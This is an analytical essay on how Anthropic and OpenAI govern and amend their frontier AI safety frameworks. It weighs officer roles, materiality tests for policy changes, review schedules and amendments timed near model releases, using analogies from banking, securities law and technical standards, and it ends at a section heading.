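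The disagreement is therefore partly about what counts as a team. Adnkronos reported that Scandinaro stayed at OpenAI to work on AI systems that improve themselves. But other senior people were leaving the company at the time, including Johannes Heidecke, who had led its safety work, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026).

None of this required an amendment to the Preparedness Framework, which assigns duties to the Safety Advisory Group and the leadership but not to the Preparedness team. OpenAI can therefore reorganize the people who gather the evidence without changing the rules for judging it. The Frontier Governance Framework, however, names the Head of Preparedness as someone who may propose updates. If OpenAI leaves that post empty, it loses one of the few people explicitly allowed to propose a stricter rule.

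### Checks on the officers

Anthropic has several checks on its Responsible Scaling Officer. In the worked case above, they would do different things:

| Check | What it could catch | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| The chief executive must agree | A judgment that the chief executive finds too lenient | A judgment that suits both of them |
| Staff can report noncompliance | Pressure on staff to hide or falsify evidence | A lenient reading that the officer has authority to make |
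| Board and Trust receive the risk report and internal feedback | Written objections to the choice of baseline | Problems that nobody wrote down; the report also usually arrives after approval |
| Outsiders review procedure about once a year | A skipped step or a missed deadline | A bad decision that followed the right steps |
| Outsiders review a risk report | Weak reasoning about the threshold | Cases in which nothing triggers a review |

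Staff can send a report to the officer or to at least one executive who does not work under the officer. If a report concerns the officer's conduct, a board member must receive it. The board gets quarterly updates on all reports, including those the company could not substantiate, so the officer can't easily hide a complaint. In March 2026 Anthropic published an updated reporting policy that also lets employees ask informally about a possible violation.

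But these reports concern breaches of the policy, and the officer decides what the policy means. An employee who thinks the 12-fold baseline is wrong may have no breach to report. OpenAI's rule is broader because its employees can raise concerns about the framework's "implementation" as well as about violations. They can also request a summary of a model's test results and the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation. However, OpenAI's framework does not require a regular outside review of whether the company followed its procedures.

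The outside reviewers of Anthropic's procedures must look at "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". They might have found the change to the autonomy test in 2024, because they could check whether the board had approved it. They would be less useful for judging whether 81-fold or 144-fold was the right threshold. A review of the risk report could address that question. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has questioned the methodology of an Anthropic risk report while agreeing that the risk was low, according to Mowshowitz.

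### How banks and listed companies separate these jobs

Banks learned the danger of combining roles from cases such as Barings, which collapsed in 1995. Nick Leeson ran both the bank's trading desk in Singapore and the office that settled the desk's trades, and he used his control of settlement to hide more than £800 million of trading losses.

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank regulators, recommended in 2015 that a bank's chief risk officer have no responsibility for business that earns revenue. It also advised against "dual hatting", in which another senior executive doubles as the risk officer. By that standard, neither a chief technology officer nor a chief science officer should be Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer. The committee said a bank should remove its risk officer only with the board's prior approval, and should generally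 disclose the removal. If OpenAI had followed a similar rule for its head of preparedness, the public would not have had to learn of the change from a disputed newspaper report.

The comparison is limited because a bank's risk officer may still draft a risk limit, interpret it and judge whether a trader has broken it. The separation is mainly meant to keep those decisions away from people who profit from taking the risk, and a separate audit team then checks the risk officer's work. For AI developers, this suggests that it is worse for the people who interpret the policy to also be responsible for building models than to also draft the policy.

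American stock exchanges have a narrower rule for codes of ethics. On Nasdaq, only the board can approve a waiver for a director or executive officer, and the company must disclose it within four business days. An executive could try to avoid this by interpreting the code so that no waiver is needed. Securities regulators partly prevent this for a company's most senior officers. If the company learns of a material departure from the code and does nothing within a reasonable time, it has granted an "implicit waiver", which it must also disclose.

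Under a similar rule, Anthropic's officer could still interpret the scaling policy, but an interpretation that exempted a pending model from a safeguard would need board approval and would become public within days. Board approval does not guarantee a good decision. In 1999, despite the company's ethics code, Enron's directors allowed its chief financial officer to run partnerships that did business with the company, and those partnerships later contributed to Enron's collapse.

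### The argument for keeping the roles together

The main objection to separating the roles is that few people understand these models well enough to do any of the four jobs. In 2024, an outsider with authority over the wording might have made Anthropic keep a weaker test because the policy named it. Anthropic says its threshold for automated research "has proven difficult to operationalize" even for the people who wrote it. A director or lawyer with no technical background might interpret the policy too literally, or defer to the officer and only add delay. Anthropic also notes that there are no well-established organizations yet for reviewing such risk reports.

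This is a strong argument for letting the officer draft rules and advise on their meaning, but a much weaker one for giving the officer the final say while a release is pending. A director doesn't need to know how to measure algorithmic efficiency to ask why the officer chose the 12-fold baseline after seeing the estimate. If Anthropic recorded its baseline before the tests, the officer could still use their expertise to shape the rule but would have less room to fit it to the result.

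Companies also sometimes use their discretion to be more cautious. OpenAI says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to meet a higher safety standard. Sending every interpretation to the board would slow such cautious decisions too, so it makes more sense to require a second decision-maker only when an interpretation lowers a requirement.

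Mathur reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants to go further, with a law that would give independent evaluators employee-like access to AI companies and let regulators block the release or internal use of models that pose unacceptable risks. The evaluators could build the technical knowledge that outside reviewers now lack, and could see the baseline a company rejected as well as the one it chose. The final say on applying the rules would move from the companies to regulators.

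## What counts as a material change

Some amendment rules apply only to material changes, so someone has to decide which changes qualify. For OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, the company's legal function probably decides. Only the updates it considers material have to go to the two boards and have their reasons published.

This gives the lawyers considerable power, even over one-word edits. A model reaches the second of OpenAI's three tiers for hacking ability if, among other things, it can automate entire operations against "reasonably hardened targets". If staff asked to delete "reasonably", a model that could break into an ordinary company but not a well-defended bank might drop to the lowest tier. Neither board would have to see the edit if the lawyers called it a wording fix, but if they called it material, both boards would see it and the public would get an explanation within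 30 days. California's SB 53 leaves the same room for interpretation, since neither it nor OpenAI's framework defines "material".

Anthropic's amendment clause doesn't distinguish material changes from other changes, since the company's board approves every change. How a change is labeled still affects whether outsiders check it. Readers who see Anthropic call a revision "mostly clarificatory" may not open the redline.

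### The reasonable investor

American securities law has the best-developed test of materiality. In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), a case about what a company must tell shareholders before a vote, the US Supreme Court held that an omitted fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important in deciding how to vote. In other words, the fact must significantly alter the "total mix" of information available. The Court rejected a broader standard that would have covered any fact a shareholder *might* find important, partly because it feared that companies would bury shareholders in trivia.

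The Court applied the same test to stock trading in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988). Basic, a manufacturer, had publicly denied holding merger talks that were under way. The Court held that the importance of an event that might not happen, such as a merger, depends on both its probability and its magnitude.

That approach suits safety frameworks, which mostly concern unlikely events with very large consequences. But investors and the public can weigh the same event differently. Suppose the theft of a model would cause $100 billion of damage, and an amendment raises the yearly chance of a theft by 0.1 percentage points. The expected damage rises by $100 million a year, which is 0.005% of the value of a $2 trillion company, and other people would bear much of the loss. A reasonable investor could ignore the amendment, or welcome it if it saved money, while the people at risk would consider it important.

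One solution is to judge whether a change is material from the standpoint of an external safety researcher. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) already uses this standard for published risk reports. It counts a report as "significantly redacted" if it leaves out information that "a reasonable external safety researcher" would consider important in judging the overall risk, so that readers can't tell whether they agree with Anthropic's conclusions. Any one of the Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can make that finding, so management can't prevent it alone. Anthropic could apply the same standard to policy amendments and let any of the same four parties find that a change is material.

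A reader's reaction to a policy change depends on what the company has said before. *responsible scaling policy v3*, an Anthropic employee's personal post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the company could always revise its policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if competitors didn't adopt similar ones. But the post concedes that readers could easily have thought Anthropic was binding itself. A researcher who knew about the warning would have found version 3.0 less surprising than one who had read only the policy's opening lines.

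A developer could exploit this by warning readers that any part of its policy may change. OpenAI describes its tier for harmful manipulation, and most of its tiers for loss of control, as exploratory and open to substantial change. It could later argue that nobody who had read that description would consider a new tier important. That argument seems weak, since readers who know that a threshold may move still don't know which way or how far.

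### A decision test

Under a decision test, a change is material if at least one decision the company has made, or can foresee making, would come out differently under the new text. Staff could apply the test by working through past threshold findings, past release approvals and some hypothetical models under both versions of the policy. Deleting the word "reasonably" would be material under this test, but a long rewrite that left every result the same would not.

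Testing whether a policy change would have altered past decisions would tend to miss changes to who receives information or who checks a decision. If a company stopped asking a second team to review its risk assessments, every past decision might come out the same, but the next mistake would be harder to catch.

The result also depends on which cases the staff think of. When Anthropic rewrote its threshold for automated AI research in April 2026, it left open the case of steady or slowing progress and settled it only in July. Anyone applying a decision test in April could easily have missed that case too.

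### A direction test

Under a direction test, the only criterion is whether any obligation becomes weaker. A higher threshold, a later deadline, a softer verb or a shorter list of people to inform would each make a change material, even if the company tightened something else at the same time. This test leaves the least discretion to whoever classifies the change, and someone with no technical training could apply much of it using a redline.

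The main weakness of a direction test is that it ignores every change that only strengthens a framework. It would classify the Trust's review powers in version 3.2 as a minor change, even though they were important and the people subject to the new checks had an obvious interest in how Anthropic worded them. The test would also treat a deadline that slips by one day like the removal of a major safeguard.

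Requiring a stricter procedure for deleting a promise could also discourage the candor about constraints that Williams and Freund defend. If a company can quietly ignore a promise without following that procedure, it has a reason to leave the promise in the text.

### The insider footnote in version 2.2

In a footnote to the ASL-3 security standard in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), Anthropic promised controls against "most insider risk", excluding only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Six weeks later, in version 2.2, it promised controls only against "basic" insider risk, meaning risk from people without access to the systems that process model weights. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief would need them to run it.

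The new footnote calls an insider "sophisticated" if they have continuous access to those systems or can request temporary access, regardless of their skill. If a criminal gang bribed an engineer with routine access, the old standard would probably have covered the theft, but the new one doesn't. An employee who has no access but can request it seems to fit both definitions, so the Responsible Scaling Officer or the chief executive would have to decide which applies.

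The version number suggests a small revision. Anthropic didn't call it minor or major in the changelog, but did give reasons for it. For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic was mainly worried about many people using an unguarded model, which it thought more likely to result from a jailbreak than from theft. It added that relatively few employees might be able to steal a model. For automated AI research, it said the danger generally came from sabotage by the AI system itself.

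These arguments concern whether the change was safe, not whether it was material. A safety researcher would want to examine them, and the point about the number of employees is open to challenge because one thief could publish the weights online, which would give many people an unguarded model.

The footnote also meets the decision test. If Anthropic's controls stopped outsiders and ordinary employees but not engineers with access, it could certify its security under version 2.2 but probably not under version 2.1. The new wording took effect eight days before Anthropic activated the standard for a new model. Anthropic hasn't disclosed whether its controls would have met the old wording, but the change would still affect a foreseeable decision. The change was material under the decision and direction tests, and probably to investors too, because a stolen model is also a commercial loss.

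### The clarifications in version 3.1

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) replaced the threshold for automated AI research. The old threshold was two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, in a single year. Either of two conditions now meets the threshold. The first is that Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The second is that progress is twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, automation is plausibly a large part of the reason, and the trend could lead to even greater acceleration.

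Anthropic called the revision "mostly clarificatory", but how much the threshold changed depends on the new baseline. In version 2.2, Anthropic estimated that effective compute, a measure combining computing power with better methods, had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. On that measure, two years of progress in one is a gain of 1,225-fold (35 × 35). Under version 3.1, the result depends on how much progress Anthropic would expect without AI:

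| Expected yearly gain without AI | Gain needed under version 3.1 | A year with a 600-fold gain | A year with a 1,500-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20-fold | 400-fold | Crosses 3.1 but not 3.0 | Crosses both |
| 35-fold | 1,225-fold | Crosses neither | Crosses both |
| 50-fold | 2,500-fold | Crosses neither | Crosses 3.0 but not 3.1 |

The revision could therefore change a decision in either direction, which makes it material under a decision test. It is also material under a direction test, because the condition Anthropic added about automation can only make the acceleration trigger harder to meet. The new trigger for replacing staff has the opposite effect, but under the direction test it doesn't cancel the weakening.

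The redline also shows changes that the changelog describes poorly or leaves out. In version 3.0, "separate internal reviewers" had to comment on each risk report. In version 3.1, Anthropic promises only to "solicit comprehensive internal feedback". The changelog describes this as a change in how the company uses feedback but doesn't mention that the reviewers no longer have to be separate.

Another edit changed which internal models a risk report must cover. Version 3.0 included an internal model if it could pose significant risks beyond those of Anthropic's public models. Version 3.1 instead compares it with the models in earlier risk reports. Suppose a report has already covered an internal model more dangerous than anything Anthropic has released, and the company then builds another just as dangerous. Version 3.0 required the next report to cover the new model, while version 3.1 might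 not. Version 3.1 is stricter when Anthropic has released a dangerous model since the last report and then builds an equally dangerous internal one.

The changelog doesn't list this edit, so it could only fall under "minor edits for style or clarity". It doesn't fit there, because it can change what Anthropic has to disclose. The omission may have been an oversight, and readers could find the edit in the redline Anthropic published. Still, it shows that whoever writes the changelog classifies changes in practice, even when the amendment clause has no category for material ones.

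### Access to unredacted reports in version 3.4

Version 3.4 gives minimally redacted risk reports to the regular-clearance staff who no longer receive unredacted ones, and it guarantees the full text to only 200 employees. If 4,000 people had regular clearance, that minimum would be equivalent to one in 20 of them. The policy doesn't specify who chooses the 200.

An investor would hardly care about this change, but a safety researcher might. Anthropic still points to "a large number of employees" who can raise concerns if the public report leaves out something important, but under the new rule fewer people can compare that report with the full one. Still, 200 readers is a lot, and Anthropic has a plausible security reason for limiting access as it grows.

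Letting fewer employees read the full report would change a threshold finding or release decision only if the one person who would have noticed a problem was among those excluded. The change seems minor on its own, though the direction test flags it.

The other changes in version 3.4 were material. To cross the threshold, progress must now be double the fastest sustained rate Anthropic has seen without significant help from AI, as well as double the expected rate. Further acceleration must also seem "likely", whereas version 3.1 required only that the trend "could" lead to it. Both edits make the threshold harder to cross. A version is as material as its most important change, so a company shouldn't be able to avoid a stricter procedure by bundling that change with small ones.

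### OpenAI's removal of persuasion

When OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it had not rated any model above medium in that category, so the removal would not have changed any past release decision. But it removed a limit on future releases. Under the 2023 version, OpenAI could release only models that scored medium or lower with safeguards in place, so a model that scored high for persuasion would have had to wait for better safeguards.

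A decision test limited to past decisions would have classified this change as minor, although it removed an entire category of risk from the policy. The test therefore has to include foreseeable decisions, even though identifying them depends on the imagination of whoever classifies the change. Several researchers considered the change important enough to argue about in public.

### Results

| Change | Important to a reasonable investor? | Important to a reasonable safety researcher? | Could a decision change? | Does any obligation become weaker? | Overall |
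|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.2: narrower protection against insiders | Probably | Yes | Yes | Yes | Material |
| Anthropic 3.1: new research threshold | Possibly, if crossing it causes delays | Yes | Yes, either way | Yes | Material |
| Anthropic 3.1: coverage of internal models | No | Probably | Yes, either way | Yes, in some cases | Material |
| Anthropic 3.2: Trust's review powers | Probably not | Yes | Yes | No | Material |
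| Anthropic 3.4: fewer readers of unredacted reports | No | Possibly | Probably not | Yes | Minor taken alone |
| Anthropic 3.4: harder research threshold | Possibly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Material |
| OpenAI 2025: persuasion removed | Probably not | Yes | Yes, in future | Yes | Material |

The investor test performs worst, since it clearly catches only the change that could make the company lose a valuable asset. The decision test matches the overall judgment in every row, but those judgments were made afterwards, with time to look for cases. An employee classifying a draft a week before a deadline would probably find fewer cases.

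### Many small changes

A company could also weaken a framework through a series of amendments that are each too small to count as material. Anthropic's rules on internal scrutiny of risk reports have moved partly in this direction. In April 2026, the company stopped requiring separate reviewers. In July, it reduced the number of people entitled to the unredacted report and allowed a report to omit models put into use in the 30 days before publication. Anthropic must still analyze an omitted model separately if it is significantly more capable than those it has already analyzed.

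Each of these edits is defensible as a practical adjustment, but together they reduce the number of people who can find a mistake before the public sees the report. Over the same months, Anthropic also gave the Trust its review powers and began requiring itself to disclose every redaction, so not every change weakened oversight. Judging the overall effect means considering all of these changes together, which a test applied to one amendment at a time never requires.

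Accountants have a similar problem with small errors. Suppose a company understates a debt by another $2 million every year for ten years. Each year's error may be too small to matter, but by the end the debt is understated by $20 million. In 2006, the staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission told companies to measure both the current year's error and the accumulated total. If either is material, the company has to correct its accounts.

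Anthropic has used the same idea for testing models. Under version 2.2, a model needed a comprehensive assessment if it had at least four times the effective compute of "the last model that underwent a comprehensive assessment". If Anthropic had assessed one model and then built three more, each with 1.6 times the effective compute of the one before, the third would have needed an assessment (1.6 × 1.6 × 1.6 ≈ 4.1). Anthropic also required an assessment once six months of other improvements had accumulated.

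A materiality test could work in the same way by comparing each draft with both the previous version and the last version that received a full review. For the research threshold, the second comparison gives a clearer answer than comparing successive versions. The April revision could make the acceleration trigger easier or harder to meet, depending on the baseline. But the July version requires double the fastest extended rate on record, and that rate can't be lower than the 2018–2024 average if the record includes that period. The trigger is therefore at least as hard to meet as in version 3.0, and probably harder.

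### The cost of treating every edit as material

The simplest way to avoid these disputes is to treat every edit as material. Anthropic's approval rule already does this, though it takes up some of the directors' time. Versions 3.1 to 3.4 took effect over 97 days, and the changelog lists 14 changes between them, plus the typo corrections. Directors who receive many small edits may read each one less carefully, much as the Supreme Court feared shareholders would if companies disclosed every trivial fact.

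Treating every edit as material causes more problems when the procedure for material changes is stricter. If every edit needed the Trust's consent and a month's notice, Anthropic would have a reason to save small fixes for the next large revision, where they would be harder to notice. Until then, its officers would have to interpret wording they already knew was unclear, and would do so in private.

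Recording a change takes much less work than debating it. A company can publish a redline of every edit, including typo corrections, and reserve board review or a notice period for edits that meet the decision test or the direction test. It could also be required to give a one-sentence reason for treating any other edit as minor. Under that requirement, Anthropic would have had to explain why the new rule on internal models was only a matter of style or clarity, and OpenAI's lawyers would have to do the same before they deleted "reasonably".

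## Scheduled reviews and revisions made as needed

A developer can promise to review its safety framework by a certain date, or it can wait until someone thinks the text needs revising. OpenAI has promised annual reviews of both its frameworks. Anthropic sets no date for reviewing its scaling policy, and its Responsible Scaling Officer proposes updates "as needed".

A company that promised to review its framework every January could keep that promise without changing a word, if it decided the framework was still adequate. It could also rewrite the framework in March, because a scheduled review doesn't prevent earlier changes. Only a separate promise not to amend the framework between reviews would confine changes to the schedule, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has made one.

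OpenAI records its risk assessments of particular models in model reports, and every six months it decides whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It won't consider an update necessary if a model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under the EU's code. So OpenAI could keep to this schedule for years without changing a report.

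### What the developers have promised

OpenAI will assess its Frontier Governance Framework at least once every 12 months. Its legal function considers factors such as:

- changes in the law or in regulators' guidance
- changes in the capabilities of frontier models and related technologies
- new approaches to safeguards
- incidents affecting the industry
- new industry standards and best practices

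The wording leaves unclear whether these factors can lead to an early assessment or only guide the annual one. Each assessment considers whether the framework and the factors themselves are adequate.

OpenAI counts the 12 months from the "Effective Dates" of California's SB 53 and the EU's code. SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, so the first assessment is due by January 1, 2027. The AI Act's duties for these models began in August 2025, but the European Commission couldn't enforce them until August 2026. OpenAI's first European deadline was therefore in August 2026 or will be in August 2027, depending on which date counts.

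OpenAI also promises to review the Preparedness Framework, and possibly update it, at least once a year. It published the current version in April 2025, so a review was due by April 2026. The amendment clause doesn't require OpenAI to publish the result of a review, so outsiders can't tell whether it missed the deadline or reviewed the text in time and found nothing it needed to change.

When Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024, it said it would review the document periodically but did not say how often.

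Anthropic once tied a review to an event instead of a date. In version 2.1 of its policy, it committed to reevaluating its whole list of capability thresholds whenever it upgraded to a new set of safeguards. It made such an upgrade in May 2025, when it activated its ASL-3 protections, but the next version of the policy came nine months later. The current version does not include this commitment.

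Anthropic does have other regular checks, including a risk report every three to six months and an outside review of its procedures about once a year. These cover how dangerous its models are and whether it followed its rules. Neither requires anyone to ask whether the rules are still right. However, SB 53 requires an annual review of whichever document counts as the company's framework.

### The version histories

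Anthropic gives an effective date for every version of its policy:

| Version | Effective date | Days since the previous version |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 19, 2023 | – |
| 2.0 | October 15, 2024 | 392 |
| 2.1 | March 31, 2025 | 167 |
| 2.2 | May 14, 2025 | 44 |
| 3.0 | February 24, 2026 | 286 |
| 3.1 | April 2, 2026 | 37 |
| 3.2 | April 29, 2026 | 27 |
| 3.3 | May 26, 2026 | 27 |
| 3.4 | July 8, 2026 | 43 |

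The average gap between revisions of Anthropic's policy is 128 days, but the median is only about 44, because five of the eight revisions fell in 2026. The longest gap was 27 days longer than a year. If Anthropic had promised to amend its policy annually, it would have broken that promise in 2024, but it could have kept a promise to review the policy annually by holding a meeting in September and adopting the new text in October.

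The four revisions after version 3.0 seem partly to fix problems in a new document. Two of them, versions 3.1 and 3.4, changed the same threshold for automated AI research. A longer review before February might have caught the ambiguity that readers noticed within weeks. Anthropic says the problem behind the July change came up in further discussion, so a longer review would have been less likely to catch it.

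OpenAI replaced the first version of its Preparedness Framework after about 16 months, and the second had been in place for 19 months by mid-November 2026. Google DeepMind published the first three versions of its framework on May 17, 2024, February 4, 2025, and September 22, 2025, at intervals of 263 and 230 days. Of the three companies, Anthropic has made the least definite promise to review its framework and has revised it most often.

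Anthropic then went at least four months without revising its safety policy. During that time it published a risk report, revised its Frontier Safety Roadmap and announced that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. The number of policy versions is therefore a poor measure of how much a company's safety decisions are changing.

### Timing and commercial pressure

The main argument for scheduled reviews is that the company picks the date before it knows what launches or disputes it will be dealing with at the time. When a company revises its framework at a time of its own choosing, readers have to wonder why it chose that moment. City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* linked version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework to competition between developers. It also reported that the US defense secretary was threatening to cancel Anthropic's Pentagon contracts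 that week. The dispute was about military uses of Claude and may have had nothing to do with the rewrite, but its timing made the rewrite look worse. If Anthropic had set a review date a year earlier, it could easily have explained the timing.

Anthropic said it rewrote the policy because it had learned a great deal in more than two years about the policy's benefits and shortcomings. That explanation is reasonable, but it would apply equally well to a rewrite made at a scheduled review.

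The July revision is a harder case because Anthropic was already close to the threshold it was changing. Version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, made the threshold for automated research harder to cross. METR, which later reviewed that part of the August risk report, considers it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July 15, according to Zinner. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic lean toward thinking it had not. If Anthropic had revised the definition at an annual review the previous autumn, it would probably have known less about which wording suited it.

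Anthropic still declared the threshold met in November, so the July revision did not let it avoid that conclusion for long. This is some evidence of good faith, but the general concern remains because another company might revise a threshold for the same stated reasons and never declare it met.

Scheduled reviews would do little to shield a safety policy from ongoing pressure such as competition, which was one of Anthropic's reasons for version 3.0. If a company may also amend its framework between reviews, it can still change the framework when the pressure is greatest. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic can change its policy "at any time", so readers mainly have to trust the company. The same is true of OpenAI's frameworks, despite their annual reviews.

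Outsiders would still benefit from knowing the date of the main review. Anthropic's five versions in 2026 took effect within 134 days, and version 3.3 replaced version 3.2 after only 27 days, which left researchers little time to study version 3.2 while it was in effect. If everyone knew that the main review took place each January, researchers could gather evidence in the autumn, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust could arrange technical advice before the board asked for its views.

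### Errors that cannot wait

The argument for revising policies as needed is that AI changes quickly. An Anthropic spokesperson told City AM that the company had said from the beginning that it would have to "rapidly iterate and improve the policy". Events in late 2026 give this some support, though it also sounds like a convenient answer to critics.

In the August risk report, Anthropic said that leading indicators pointed to less than a twofold acceleration. On November 2, it told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Eight days later, it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. As Zinner points out, waiting for benchmark trends to confirm faster progress can make a safety decision lag behind the research it is supposed to govern. If Anthropic could have amended its policy only at a review each September,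 it would have had to wait ten months to correct any problem with the threshold that the November decision exposed.

Companies also create new safeguards at short notice. On November 30, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Anthropic may lengthen the wait, which is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends. A ban on amendments between reviews would have kept even this modest rule out of the scaling policy until the next review.

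However, a company that can amend its framework at any time may not do so promptly. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes Anthropic's recent voluntary actions as steps "which we hope to formalize over time". Until Anthropic writes the waiting period into its scaling policy, it could shorten the wait without using the amendment procedure. A scheduled review would at least require someone to consider adding the waiting period to the policy.

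Deadlines can also lead to rushed work, as Anthropic found with its three-month testing interval. A policy review is rushed too if staff start it late and mainly want to finish on time.

An equally serious problem with revising as needed is that someone first has to notice the need. Anthropic acknowledged in its November filings that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration in its development until after it had occurred. A company that misses such a change won't know to revise its rules in response. A scheduled review helps because it makes people reexamine parts of the framework that nobody has complained about.

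### A flaw found one month after the review

Suppose Anthropic had adopted version 3.0 on February 24, 2026, after an annual review, and had promised not to amend it before the next one. On March 24, a reader points out that the research threshold could refer to either researchers' productivity or the rate of AI progress. These differ because, as Anthropic notes, doubling the inputs to research doesn't necessarily double progress.

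A new model then doubles researchers' productivity but makes progress only 1.5 times as fast. It crosses the threshold on one reading and not on the other. What happens next depends on the revision rule:

| Rule | When the wording changes | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Changes only at the annual review | February 24, 2027, which is 337 days after the reader's discovery | Officers have to choose a reading themselves in the meantime |
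| Changes as needed | As soon as the board approves them | The company uses the correction to make other changes |
| Annual review plus temporary urgent corrections | As soon as the board approves the correction, but only until the next review | The company calls ordinary changes urgent |

If Anthropic could change its policy only at the annual review, it would have to publish at least one risk report, and perhaps as many as four, before it could fix the wording. Each report would have to discuss whether Anthropic had crossed a threshold it knew was ambiguous. Anthropic could reduce the harm by announcing its interpretation, but that would amount to amending the policy without a board vote.

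Anthropic fixed the ambiguous wording in version 3.1, 37 days after version 3.0. The same version also added the condition about automation and dropped the requirement for separate internal reviewers. The ambiguity was a good reason to act before the next annual review, but the change to the reviewers could have waited until then.

### The mixed rule for technical standards

Technical standards organizations have long dealt with this problem. The International Organization for Standardization reviews each of its standards at least every five years. Its members vote on whether to confirm, revise or withdraw the standard, so a review that changes nothing still produces a recorded decision. OpenAI could similarly publish a dated notice whenever it reviews the Preparedness Framework and leaves it unchanged.

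The US National Fire Protection Association publishes a new edition of the National Electrical Code, its rules for safe wiring, every three years. If someone finds a dangerous error between editions, the association can issue a "tentative interim amendment". The technical committee votes separately on whether the correction is technically sound and whether the situation is an emergency, and both votes need a three-quarters majority.

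The correction takes effect before the next edition, but the association also treats it as a proposal for that edition and puts it through the full procedure, including public comment. If the proposal fails, the correction ends with the old edition. People can therefore get an urgent fix without avoiding the normal review.

A safety framework could use the same arrangement with shorter intervals. In the worked example, Anthropic's board could have chosen an interpretation of the threshold in early April and confirmed or replaced it at the next annual review. The new condition about automation and the change to internal reviewers would have been postponed until that review.

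An AI developer would need a modified expiry rule. A temporary correction to the electrical code usually lapses only after a committee of people from different organizations has considered it, but a company's board could let an inconvenient safeguard lapse by doing nothing. If Anthropic had added its 14-day waiting period as an urgent correction, for example, the rule would lapse unless the directors voted to keep it.

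One answer is to let urgent changes expire only if they weaken a requirement, and to keep urgent safeguards in force until the board removes them. This rule is easy to apply to a waiting period, but harder to apply to a change like version 3.1's revision of the research threshold, which could make the threshold easier or harder to cross depending on the baseline. For those changes, the company could require the board to vote by a fixed date and publish its reasons whichever way it decides. Anthropic could tie the date to its risk reports, since it already described policy changes in the August report and would only need to add the board's decision on each urgent change.

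## Amendments made shortly before a model release

A company that may amend its framework at any time may do so in the week before a launch. Anthropic and OpenAI have both come close to this, and each time there is an obvious suspicion that the company changed a rule because its new model was about to trigger it. To establish that, a critic would have to show that:

- the old text would have bound the company when it released the model
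- the company knew this when it decided on the amendment
- the new text does not bind it

Suppose a framework requires outside testing of any model that scores 60% or more on a hacking test. A new model scores 64% on March 1, the company raises the threshold to 70% on March 8, and it releases the model a week later without the testing. This case meets all three conditions. If the model had scored 55%, the old rule would not have required testing. If staff had settled on the new threshold in January, before anyone could test the model, they would not have known that it would exempt this model. If the new threshold were 62%, the company would still have to get the testing done.

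Outsiders can often check the old and new versions of a policy against the system card, the report on tests and safeguards that a developer publishes with a model. They have much more difficulty finding out what the company knew when it decided on a change, because the evidence is in drafts, early test results and board minutes. They can't reliably infer it from the date the change takes effect. Anthropic's board has to approve each amendment, for example, so the company's officers may have decided to propose a change weeks before that date.

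Meeting all three conditions would show that the company concluded the rule needed changing when it had a model waiting and knew what burden the old rule would impose. The change could still be justified, because a company may not realize that it drafted a rule badly until it first has to apply it.

### How often it happens by chance

Frontier developers release models so often that many amendments will come shortly before a release by chance. If a company has eight evenly spaced releases a year, the 14-day periods before them total 112 days. A randomly timed amendment then has a 31% chance of falling in one of these periods (112 ÷ 365) and a 69.3% chance of falling outside them all. With five independent amendments, the chance that at least one falls in such a period is about 84% (1 − 0.693⁵), and the chance that three or more do is about 17%.

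The same assumption gives a rough idea of how surprising each real case is:

| Amendment | Release | Gap | Chance of a gap this short |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 15, 2025 | o3 | 1 day | 2% |
| Anthropic's version 2.2, May 14, 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 8 days | 18% |
| Anthropic's version 3.3, May 26, 2026 | Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | 14 days | 31% |
| Anthropic's version 3.4, July 8, 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 16 days | 35% |

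These percentages are illustrative. With four releases a year, the 31% would fall to 15%. Anthropic's 2026 amendments were also not independent, since each adjusted the same new document. These cases attract attention because the gaps are short, so they are not a fair sample of all amendments.

A short gap between an amendment and a release is still some evidence of evasion. Assume that a company trying to avoid a trigger would always amend its policy within 14 days before a release, and that an amendment made for other reasons has a 31% chance of falling in that window. A short gap then multiplies the odds of evasion by about 3.3, which raises a prior probability of 10% to about 27%.

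The real effect is probably smaller, because companies have good reasons to amend their frameworks before a release. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic promised to specify the safeguards for each threshold "at minimum before training or deploying any model that reaches that threshold". It also promised to add further thresholds when it upgraded a model's protections, if more dangerous abilities would need stronger protections. A company that kept these promises would often amend its policy while preparing a more capable model. If 60% of innocent amendments fell within 14 days before a release, the same reader should raise their estimate from 10% to only 16%.

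### The insider exclusion and Claude Opus 4

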